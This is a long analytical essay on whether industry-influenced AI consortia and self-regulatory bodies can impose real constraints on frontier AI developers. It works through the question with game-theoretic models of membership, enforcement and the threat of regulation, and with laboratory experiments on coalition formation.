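# Whether industry-shaped multi-stakeholder consortia can constrain powerful AI companies

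## What an industry-shaped consortium is and what would count as a constraint

In AI governance, a consortium is a standing body in which separate organisations jointly produce rules, standards or guidance. It is multi-stakeholder if some of its members come from outside the industry, such as charities, universities or government agencies. It is industry-shaped if the companies its rules would bind strongly influence its agenda. Many AI consortia are both. The members whose conduct matters most are the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

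Such bodies face a trade-off between breadth (how many of the relevant companies and other groups take part) and stringency (how far a rule goes beyond what members already do). A rule that every frontier developer accepts covers the whole field, and no developer loses business to a rival that ignores it. But membership is voluntary, so any company that could leave can limit what the rule requires. Suppose five developers would accept at most two, four, six, eight and ten weeks of outside testing before each release. A rule that keeps all five can require at most two weeks. A six-week rule would lose the two developers least willing to test and keep the other three.

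The numbers in that example can change. A company will accept a stricter rule if it would lose more by leaving, perhaps because large customers buy only from members, or because of a regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose its own rules if it judges the industry's too weak. Game theorists have modeled this bargain formally. For AI, the open question is how much a leading developer would lose by leaving.

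The Dumfries House Principles for AI had wide support but required little. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended their launch at Buckingham Palace in December 2026, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The backers did not intend the principles to shape future regulation. One principle reads: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A company would struggle to breach it, which may partly explain why the executives attended, but the launch is not evidence that a smaller group would have written stricter principles.

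### Five forms of body

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It is an open multi-stakeholder forum whose members include companies, charities, universities and media organisations, and it publishes guidance that anyone may follow. The Frontier Model Forum is only for developers, and its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is a useful comparison because it shows what the leading companies agree on when no other groups take part.

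In a government-convened consortium, a public agency invites the members and controls the drafting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium this way in 2024, with more than 200 organisations. A standards committee writes technical standards. For example, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, drafts standards that companies can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

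A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government supervisor. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry funds FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The Cato Institute notes that under FINRA and its predecessors, industry participants wrote the rules, inspected firms and could expel members, while the SEC reviewed the rules and kept authority over consequential decisions.

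Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a similar body for AI, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on a standards body in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies intended to proceed without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers, and 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that its membership rules were also undecided. Supervision would be hard to add later without a new law or a role for the SEC, which Fortune (2026) describes as the only US federal agency with explicit statutory authority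 to delegate powers to such organisations.

| Form and example | Who may join | Who pays | Who decides | What happens to a member that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open multi-stakeholder forum: Partnership on AI | Companies, charities, universities, media organisations | Companies and philanthropic funders | A board with company and non-profit directors | Nothing formal; the guidance is voluntary |
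| Developers-only club: Frontier Model Forum | Companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale and have a safety record | Member companies | A board of member companies' representatives | The membership criteria name no penalty |
| Government-convened consortium: NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium | Organisations with relevant expertise that sign an agreement with NIST | The US government; members supply staff time | NIST | Nothing formal; the guidance is voluntary |
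| Standards committee: CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | Largely the experts' employers | Experts by consensus, then national bodies by vote | No penalty from the committee; the company must show compliance with the law by other means |
| Self-regulatory organisation: planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Not announced; the industry pays for FINRA | Not announced | Not announced; FINRA can discipline and expel |

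The right-hand column of the table has the least in it. Of the four existing bodies, only JTC 21 produces texts with a legal consequence, and that consequence comes from the AI Act.

### What companies bring

The practical case for including AI companies in a consortium is that they understand their models better than outsiders do and control access to them. An outside laboratory can buy access to a released model, but it normally needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased one, or one with its safeguards switched off. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight, takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions that governments currently struggle to provide. Companies already share some of that expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists security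 vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols among the things its members have shared, though this is the Forum's own account.

Another attraction of consortia is speed, at least relative to legislation. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to arrange information-sharing from its launch in July 2023. Its members signed the voluntary agreement twenty months later, in March 2025. The EU's AI Act took forty months from proposal to entry into force in August 2024, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that its duties for high-risk systems will now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

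Companies that help write a rule tend to adopt it, since their engineers know what it means and their managers have already agreed to it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a body under the Linux Foundation that develops open protocols for AI agents, announced in February that it had added 97 members, for a total of 146. Companies gain directly when their products work together, so the foundation's growth is weak evidence about how many would join a body whose rules cost them money.

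Safety rules are harder because a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to the others. An article in Lawfare describes this collective action problem as central to AI risk and proposes federally supervised self-regulatory organisations as the answer. On that view, the companies' participation is valuable chiefly because it lets each of them accept a burden knowing that its rivals bear it too. The argument depends on federal supervision, since a company that doubts its rivals' compliance would still fear losing ground by slowing down.

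### How companies gain control of the agenda

Agenda control is the power to decide which questions a body takes up and which options reach a decision. It can matter more than votes. If a committee only considers how developers should report their own test results, it won't vote on requiring outsiders to do the testing. Companies gain this power through money, seats and votes, staff time to draft documents, information that only they hold, and the threat to leave.

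Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees (*Our mission*), and the Forum asks each company for at least three years of financial support (*Membership*). Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. A body with that income can convene experts and publish papers, but it could hardly run its own tests on every major model, so it would also depend on its members for testing.

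Companies that fund a consortium need not control it, however. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), industry would fund the body, a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the federal government would oversee the whole arrangement.

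The companies that pay for the Frontier Model Forum hold every seat on its board, and they mostly send policy staff, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. In a larger body, who chairs the board may matter more than how many seats a company holds. The Agentic AI Foundation appointed a director at Amazon Web Services to chair its governing board and help set its strategic priorities. It also tells new members that they can "directly shape emerging standards".

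A consortium votes on a text only after months of drafting, which is done by whichever organisations can spare the staff. A large company can lend a salaried employee to a working group for a year, while a charity with two policy officers has to choose which groups to skip. The Forum's biology working group brought together experts from inside and outside the member companies, and its meetings informed three papers. One paper sorted the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep private. Some secrecy is sensible, because detailed results could help someone build a weapon, but the paper reflected the thinking of the member firms, which a disclosure rule would bind.

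Private information gives the drafter more influence. When a developer tells a committee that a test would take three months or expose trade secrets, the other members often can't check the claim and may accept a weaker clause in good faith.

Shared commercial interests can also steer a body's work even without a dispute. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* cited a Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one. Sharing this information may have some security value, but the companies had a clear business reason to do it.

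The threat to leave is the hardest route to document because nobody has to voice it. Drafters who expect a clause to drive away a leading developer can drop it before the meeting, leaving no record in the minutes. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's role in European standard-setting and the wide discretion the AI Act leaves to providers could weaken the constraints on AI agents. Their argument is a legal one about how the system might work, so it doesn't establish how often companies have weakened a text.

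### Four tests of a constraint

Companies can influence a rule heavily and still end up with a strict one, so the rule itself needs examining, along with what companies do under it. A constraint is a requirement that makes a company do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. Four questions help to identify one:

- Is the rule stricter than current practice?
- Does someone other than the company verify that it complied?
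- Does a breach carry a sanction, such as a fine, expulsion or public naming?
- Would the company have acted in the same way anyway?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the pledges AI companies made to the US government in 2023 fell short on most of these points. The pledges were often vaguely worded, had no mechanism for monitoring implementation and, being voluntary, carried no penalties. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include disclosures that would show whether companies changed their behavior.

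A hypothetical rule to "test models before release" would meet none of the criteria for a constraint if it were only a pledge. Frontier developers already test their models, and a company could satisfy the wording by having the team that built the model question it for an afternoon. No outsider would see the results, and a company that skipped the test would lose nothing.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored a real commitment on red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. The commitment gave no criteria for success, so they split it into three yes-or-no questions: whether the company did red-teaming internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether the work covered the risks named in the commitment. But they could score only what companies had published, so a company that got a zero on a question might have done the work without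 publishing it.

The scope of the commitments was also a problem. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a company could release a model as powerful as its best rival's without the commitments applying to it. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

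Now suppose a consortium rewrites the invented rule as a specified and audited duty. Before a member releases a model that outscores all its earlier models on a fixed set of benchmarks, an accredited outside team gets four weeks of access, with the safeguards on and off. The team runs published tests of how much the model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the model scores above a stated limit, the member must add safeguards and pass a second round of tests before release. The consortium publishes the outcome and fines any member that releases early.

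This version is stricter than current practice for some members but not others. A developer that now gives outsiders one week must give them three more, so the clause constrains it, but one that already gives them five weeks doesn't have to change anything.

Verification depends on who picks the auditors and what they are allowed to see. The six companies that signed the Trump administration's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please that company. A consortium could weaken that incentive by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

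A fine deters a company that weighs only money if p × F is greater than G, where p is the probability that the consortium detects the breach, F is the fine and G is the company's gain from releasing early. Suppose a four-week head start is worth $80 million and the fine is $50 million. The company then profits from breaking the rule even if detection is certain. A public release is easy to notice, so the size of the fine matters most here, but p could be far lower for a duty about how a company uses a model internally. Expulsion deters a company only if it would lose something valuable by leaving the consortium.

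A company might obey a rule at real expense even if no one enforces it, so a rule can be a constraint without audits or fines. Without them, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is complying, and compliance depends on its goodwill even when a breach would be most profitable.

It is hardest to establish what the company would have done anyway. One obstacle is a selection effect, meaning that members already differed from non-members before joining. The Frontier Model Forum says it requires companies to have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a model's deployment before they can join. If its members test more than other companies do, this requirement could explain the whole difference. A new law or a frightening incident may also lead a developer to lengthen its testing in the year it joins, which could be mistaken for an effect of membership. Researchers need a credible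 comparison, such as similar companies that differ mainly in membership, but this is difficult to find with so few frontier developers.

A rule that only copies current practice may become a constraint later. If a developer is tempted to cut its outside testing from four weeks to one to keep up with competitors, and the fine deters it, the rule has made it do three weeks of testing it would otherwise have skipped, even though the rule required nothing new when the developer signed.

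## What formal models say about wide membership and strict rules

Formal models of the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules start with what each member would accept. Suppose five AI firms would accept at most 60, 40, 30, 10 and 0 days of testing before each release, on top of what they would do without an agreement. A uniform rule for all five adds nothing, because the last firm would reject any extra testing. Leaving that firm out allows a 10-day rule for the other four, which yields 40 firm-days (the number of firms times the extra days each one tests). A 30-day rule for three firms yields the most, at 90 firm-days, compared with 80 from a 40-day rule for two firms and 60 from the most willing firm alone.

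Firm-days increase with both the number of members and the strictness of the rules. In *Government Clubs*, a paper on voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Coglianese and Nash similarly treat a programme's public benefit as depending on how many firms join and what it requires of them. But the firm-days measure assumes that a day of testing is worth the same at any firm. If the worst accident would come from whichever model had the least testing, 90 firm-days at three companies might do little good, because the other two companies would release their models as before.

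The three-firm result assumes that outsiders have no effect on members, that every member follows the same rule, and that no law is expected. The table shows the firm-days each coalition yields when one of these assumptions changes.

| Members | Original assumptions | Each firm outside cuts every member's limit by 15 days | Each member tests up to its own limit | Threat of a law raises every limit to at least 20 days |
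|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0 | 140 | 100 |
| Top four | 40 | 0 | 140 | 80 |
| Top three | 90 | 0 | 130 | 90 |
| Top two | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Most willing firm alone | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Rivalry weakens an agreement the most. If members lose customers to every firm that stays outside, they will accept less testing. Suppose two firms stay outside and each reduces the testing a member will accept by 15 days. The three members' limits then fall from 60, 40 and 30 days to 30, 10 and 0, so they can't agree on any testing. The most willing firm would do no testing alone either, because it would face four rivals and its limit would fall from 60 days to 0. If each outsider reduced the limits by only 5 days, the three firms could agree on 20 days each, or 60 firm-days in total. Whether a small group of careful developers can achieve anything therefore depends heavily on how much business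 they lose by delaying.

### Compliance and punishment

Even if nearly all of a consortium's members obey its rules, that may be weak evidence that the rules constrain them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained why in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a paper about treaties. They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and who attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or social and economic change. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high, but objected that states choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

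They compared the managerial school to a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She finds that its orchestras make about as many mistakes at concerts as those in a district that hasn't cut rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

The board member should have controlled for difficulty. Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its "depth", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. That is very close to the definition of a constraint. A consortium can have perfect compliance and no depth if its rule only requires members to do what they already did.

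The model has two states, each of which would set a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Each gains when the other cuts its tariff, but in any single period each does better by keeping its own tariff high. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. If one state cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a set number of periods, during which both return to high tariffs. The treaty survives if a cheater would lose at least as much during the suspension as it would gain by cheating.

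As tariff cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so a more demanding treaty needs a longer punishment. Downs and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so a payoff in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same payoff now. With that discount factor, a tariff cut of 5 percent needs a punishment of two periods, and the largest cut that even permanent punishment can sustain is 37.19 percent.

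The same arithmetic applies to AI firms. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by skipping the agreed tests, and its rivals respond by dropping their own tests, costing the developer $4 million each period. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of retaliation cost it about $7.4 million and three cost $10.8 million, so three are enough to deter it. With a discount factor of 0.7, even permanent retaliation costs only $9.3 million, so the developer cheats. A developer that expects a short lead to bring a lasting advantage would put a low value on later periods.

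Retaliation of this kind would also work against protecting the public, because more companies would stop testing. But the model doesn't depend on it. Downs and colleagues note that enforcement can come through formal institutions, domestic law or pressure on some other issue, provided the cheater loses enough.

They then looked for demanding treaties without enforcement and found few. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. According to one interpretation they cite, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, the new World Trade Organization also made retaliation against violators almost automatic.

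Their example of oil tankers bears most directly on AI. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. It then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The switch made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. A fixed period of access for outside testers would make violations easier to see, since an auditor could check the access records.

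Some of their cases count against their argument. The treaties that reduced nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War were demanding but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues partly discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing, which makes it hard to say what the states would have done without a treaty. Their historical evidence is a set of prominent examples they chose with a thesis in mind, and it is weaker than the logic of their model. They also suggested that a regime might exclude states likely to cheat so that the rest could set and enforce a higher standard. But they wrote that they did not know whether states must sometimes choose between wide membership and serious action.

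### Rules that differ between members

In a 1998 model by the same three authors, member states vote on a single policy. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) illustrates the model with eleven states, ordered from most to least willing to cut pollution. Under majority rule, the state in the middle gets its way. If all eleven join, they adopt the policy the sixth state prefers. If only the first five join, they adopt the stricter policy the third state prefers. Gilligan argued that this trade-off between wide membership and strict rules comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy.

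In his own model, each state chooses a level of pollution. State *i* gets the following utility, where *x* is a state's actual pollution and *z* is the level it would choose for itself:

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − (sum of xⱼ² over all other states *j*)

The first term is what the state loses by departing from its preferred level, and the second is the harm it suffers from everyone else's pollution. One state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining continues. Once a treaty is in force, the members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

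Gilligan worked through a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. Under a treaty among all five, the state that proposes it emits about 0.51, three others emit 0.11 each and the fifth emits 1.34, for a total of 2.18. If the first four could somehow commit to excluding the fifth, the total would be 3.47. The fifth would still emit 2, and the three others would emit 0.33 each instead of 0.11. Those three cut more when the fifth state joins because it cuts its own emissions in return.

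In the example with five AI firms, letting each firm test up to its own limit yields 140 firm-days of testing. Admitting the least willing firm doesn't change the total, because the other four also yield 140. Gilligan's result is more favorable to wide membership, because members in his model raise their own offers when another state joins. AI developers might do the same, since a company that delays its own release gains if its rival has to delay too.

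Gilligan's model is optimistic because the fifth state's refusal would stop the whole treaty. That state would be better off outside, benefiting from everyone else's cuts without making any itself, and it signs only because the treaty would otherwise fail. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties seldom need every relevant state to ratify. If a consortium goes ahead without a reluctant developer, that developer is free to benefit from the others' restraint.

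In the treaty model, states outside the treaty also don't pollute more when members pollute less, but an AI firm could respond to its rivals' delays by releasing sooner and taking their customers. This also matters for the figure of 140 firm-days, because a consortium member that does no extra testing competes with the others exactly as an outsider would. Counting it as a member would not protect the sales of the firms that do the testing.

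Separate limits also have drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* models the choice between one agreement for all states and a tailored agreement for each. A single agreement is wasteful because it offers every state the same incentives, even though some find it much harder to comply than others. Tailored agreements multiply the work of negotiating, though this might be manageable with only a few frontier developers. A larger difficulty is that a company would have a reason to understate how much testing it could bear. This problem doesn't arise in Gilligan's model, where the proposer already knows what each state would accept.

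Gilligan accepts that the trade-off can exist. Members of a currency union, for example, have to share one money supply, and he notes that European governments discussed letting a "hard core" go ahead first. Some AI rules are similar, such as a common format for reporting incidents, which is useful only if everyone adopts it. But other rules, such as how long testing must last, could vary with a model's capabilities or a company's size.

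Broad membership also does well in a model of agreements that build up a shared benefit over time, such as climate change mitigation. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* compares tight agreements, which are narrow, demanding and long-lived, with loose ones, which are broad, undemanding and short-lived. The loose agreements leave everyone at least as well off and produce greater overall welfare. They are appealing partly because a small coalition can grow large. Frontier AI has few companies left to recruit, so that advantage would probably be smaller.

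### Reputation and the choice of forum

Reputation is one reason a firm might accept 30 extra days of testing. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reviews research on voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms agree to do more than the law requires. Some customers, investors, regulators and campaigners would like to reward cleaner firms but can't tell which ones they are. A programme with a trusted label partly solves that problem. Economists call the label's benefit a club good because the programme can deny it to non-members and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others.

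Strict standards make a label more impressive but also more expensive to earn, so fewer firms join. A larger membership can make the label better known, but if every firm has it, it no longer identifies the leaders. Some programmes deal with this by awarding grades. The LEED scheme for buildings has four, from Certified to Platinum, and firms can choose which to aim for. A consortium could grade pre-release testing in the same way, which would let it keep a reluctant developer without lowering the top standard.

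Free-riding and shirking threaten such clubs in different ways. A free rider benefits from something others work to produce, such as public trust in AI. A shirker joins and uses the label but does not do the work. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski therefore treat joining a club and obeying its rules as separate decisions, with the second likely to depend on monitoring and enforcement. Suppose one of the three firms in the 30-day coalition secretly tests for only 10 days. The coalition then yields 70 firm-days of testing, fewer than the 80 that two honest firms could have managed without the third.

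Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure and sanctions as tools against shirking. They also point out that the right remedy depends on why a firm shirks. Small firms sometimes lack the staff or knowledge to comply, and training would help them more than fines would. That explanation is less plausible for Google or Microsoft.

A club also has to persuade people that its rules will last. Outsiders may worry that the sponsors will quietly weaken the standard once the label has a good name. Potoski and Prakash think industry associations are especially likely to face this suspicion. Firms worry instead that the club will tighten its rules after they have paid to join and can't easily leave. A seat on the board would reassure a firm, but it would also help the firm block stricter rules later. Companies may therefore want to control the agenda to protect themselves against future costs,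 even if they don't object to the current rules.

*Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) compares clubs sponsored by governments, industry and environmental groups. It finds that a government that can't control a club's size may prefer to leave sponsorship to industry, if monitoring is perfect and the public benefits are low enough. Neither condition fits AI safety well, because outsiders see little of what happens before a release and the case for safety rules rests on large public benefits.

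Club theory also depends on someone rewarding good behavior. A bank that buys an AI system may pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the people at risk are not the bank or its customers.

Companies can often choose who certifies their products. Lerner and Tirole (2006) model this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. The owner of a technology or the sponsor of a standard first picks a certifier, which may be more sympathetic to sponsors or more concerned with users. The certifier studies the proposal and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve a proposal, but its approval persuades more users.

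Suppose a tough forum has a 50 percent chance of approving a company's model, and a friendly forum has a 90 percent chance. For a little-known company, approval is worth $100 million from the tough forum and $50 million from the friendly one. The company chooses the tough forum because its expected value is $50 million, compared with $45 million for the friendly one. Customers need less convincing about a famous company, so the friendly forum's approval is worth $80 million to it. This raises the friendly forum's expected value to $72 million, and the famous company chooses that forum.

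Lerner and Tirole also conclude, in general form, that more attractive standards go to friendlier certifiers and involve fewer concessions to users. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) report correlations from real standards bodies that fit this conclusion. Bodies more oriented toward sponsors required fewer concessions from them, and higher-quality standards tended to go to friendlier bodies.

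For frontier AI, this implies that the companies with the most sought-after models have the least need of a demanding forum, though their conduct matters most. A forum can favor companies only so far, because users must still believe its endorsement. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *Certifying New Technologies*, find that in a static setting a standards body can certify effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. But skeptical users protect themselves and may care little about harm to others, so a forum could satisfy every customer while doing little about risks to the public.

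Lerner and Tirole are also cautious about intervention. In their model, regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and partial regulation lowers welfare when the standard is attractive. But they count only the welfare of the sponsor and the users, so these results are a poor argument against regulating AI risks to third parties.

### The threat of a law and the role of a supervisor

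The threat of regulation can lead firms to accept limits even when customers don't reward them for it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled firms that restrain themselves to prevent a law from being passed. In the model, consumers can get a law only through costly political action. If firms voluntarily give them enough of what they want, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies campaigning for it.

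In the five-firm example, suppose a law would require 50 extra days of testing from every firm, and the public would campaign for it only if it added more than 30 days to what firms already do. If the firms offer 20 days voluntarily, the law would add only 30, so the public would not campaign. A firm that would have refused any extra testing may now accept 20 days to avoid 50. The limits become 60, 40, 30, 20 and 20, and wide membership is now the best choice because a 20-day rule for all five firms yields 100 firm-days, more than any stricter rule with fewer members.

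The law would have yielded 250 firm-days. The public may still be content with 100, because it avoids the campaign, but firms have a reason to offer no more than it takes to prevent the law. They can also lobby to make the law harder to pass. If lobbying raised the burden of the campaign from 30 days to 45, a voluntary offer of 5 days would be enough. The five-firm rule would then yield only 25 firm-days, and the three-firm coalition would again be best. Companies that can choose between testing and lobbying will presumably compare the burden of each.

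Maxwell and colleagues tested their idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce releases. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect, because conservation groups can also pressure companies through publicity or boycotts.

The example with a 20-day floor also assumes that each firm expects its own refusal to lead to the law. If four firms could prevent the law without the fifth, the fifth would prefer to let them. A holdout is easier to notice among five developers than among five hundred factories, and in the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when the whole industry joined. The threat of the law must also apply to every important rival. If the least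 willing firm is in another country and its limit stays at 0, the three-firm rule is best again, yielding 90 firm-days compared with 80 for a four-firm rule.

Governments can also supervise a self-regulator instead of replacing it, as the SEC does with FINRA. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modeled one part of that arrangement, the enforcement of rules against cheating customers. The self-regulator in their model chooses how often to investigate its members and what penalties to impose. If it serves its members, it has reason to investigate less than customers would like. But if a government supervisor can also investigate the members, the self-regulator does better to increase enforcement just enough to keep the supervisor from stepping in.

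Suppose an AI firm gains $30 million by secretly skipping its tests and would pay a $100 million penalty if an audit caught it. The firm will run the tests only if the chance of an audit is above 30 percent. Without supervision, the consortium might audit 10 percent of releases. If a government supervisor intervenes whenever the rate falls below 35 percent, the consortium audits 35 percent and the firm runs its tests. If the supervisor accepts 20 percent, the consortium audits twice as many releases as it would have on its own, but skipping the tests is still profitable. The supervisor therefore has to know how much auditing is enough, which is difficult for a government agency with little AI expertise.

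In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty compared investigations with reputational penalties, in which customers punish an agent for poor results. The threat of investigation by a self-regulator can make its members better off and their customers worse off, because it partly replaces the penalties that customers would have imposed themselves. An AI consortium could have a similar effect if large buyers stopped doing their own checks once a developer joined.

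### How well the assumptions fit frontier developers

One reason the models suit frontier AI is that it has few firms, so each one's decision to join or leave changes what the others can achieve. Having few firms also makes it easier to identify a company that breaks the rules. But it makes every member harder to replace, which gives a leading developer more power to demand a weaker rule.

AI companies are also strong rivals, which makes the results about small, strict coalitions less reassuring. The standard argument for such a coalition is that the most willing firms can do more without the others. In most of these models, a firm outside the coalition either carries on as before or gets a free benefit. But an AI developer outside the coalition can use the delays that testing causes members to win customers and hire the members' staff, and members know this when they decide how much testing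 to accept.

In the models of Gilligan and of Downs and colleagues, members respond to cheating, so they must be able to detect it. That is a reasonable assumption for tariffs but less so for the quality of a safety test or a company's internal use of an AI model. DeMarzo and colleagues' work on costly investigations is a better guide in those cases, even though it is about stockbrokers.

Reducing strictness to a number of days also hides some possible bargains. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the supposed choice between demanding agreements and wide participation is too simple because an agreement's depth has several dimensions. For instance, one developer might refuse a 30-day delay but accept outside auditors, while another might prefer the delay to letting outsiders see its model,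 so a consortium could trade one requirement against the other.

The assumption that preferences stay fixed is the most doubtful one for a multi-stakeholder body. The five firms arrive with limits of 60, 40, 30, 10 and 0 days, and nothing they hear in the meetings changes those limits. But one purpose of bringing companies together with academics and civil society is to change minds. Downs and colleagues emphasized enforcement, but they thought that new technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

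Even a modest change in one firm's limit could affect the total amount of testing. Suppose the fourth firm learns from the others that it can run most tests while it finishes other work, and its limit rises from 10 days to 25. A four-firm rule then yields 100 firm-days, more than the 90 from three firms. Discussion can also lower a limit. If the third firm learns that its rivals test less than it thought and cuts its own limit from 30 days to 20, the three-firm rule yields only 60.

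## What laboratory and field experiments show

Most of the formal models assume that a company joins a coalition whenever it gains from membership. In the five-firm example, three firms accept a 30-day testing rule even though the other two do no extra testing. Laboratory participants were less willing to join when others stayed out. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment in which 88 participants in Amsterdam could form an organisation that would bind its members. Many groups rejected organisations even though every member would have earned more than with no organisation.

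### Who joins when others can stay out

Participants played a public-goods game in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to each of the four players, including those who had contributed nothing. A player who contributed one point therefore lost 0.6 points, while the other three together gained 1.2.

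Before contributing, the players could form an organisation whose members had to put in all 20 points. Each player first said whether they were willing to join. The willing players then learned how many they were and voted on whether to go ahead, and the organisation formed only if all of them agreed. Members shared its running cost of 2 points. Non-members paid none of this and could contribute any amount.

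The table shows what players would earn if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the willing players went ahead.

| Willing players | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | How often they went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| Four | 31.5 | No outsiders | 69% |

If players cared only about points, three would form an organisation, because each member would earn 23.3 points, compared with the 20 they would keep if nobody contributed. The fourth would stay out and collect 44. But three willing players usually failed to agree. Four usually succeeded, and in the last five rounds they agreed 94 percent of the time. Of the 95 organisations that formed in this version, 79 included all four players.

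Because one refusal was enough to block agreement, the 23 percent figure could arise even if most players accepted. If three players vote independently and each accepts 61 percent of the time, all three accept only about 23 percent of the time. The same calculation would apply to a consortium that needs unanimous consent to start work.

Kosfeld and colleagues think players refused partial organisations because they disliked the inequality between members and outsiders. In a second version, each point in the pot returned 0.65 points to every player, so players gave up more by refusing. Three willing players then went ahead without the fourth 37 percent of the time, which fits that explanation. But players may also have been bargaining. They would meet the same three people in the next round, so refusing a partial organisation could put pressure on the holdout to join. Frontier developers also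 deal with each other repeatedly and could use the same tactic.

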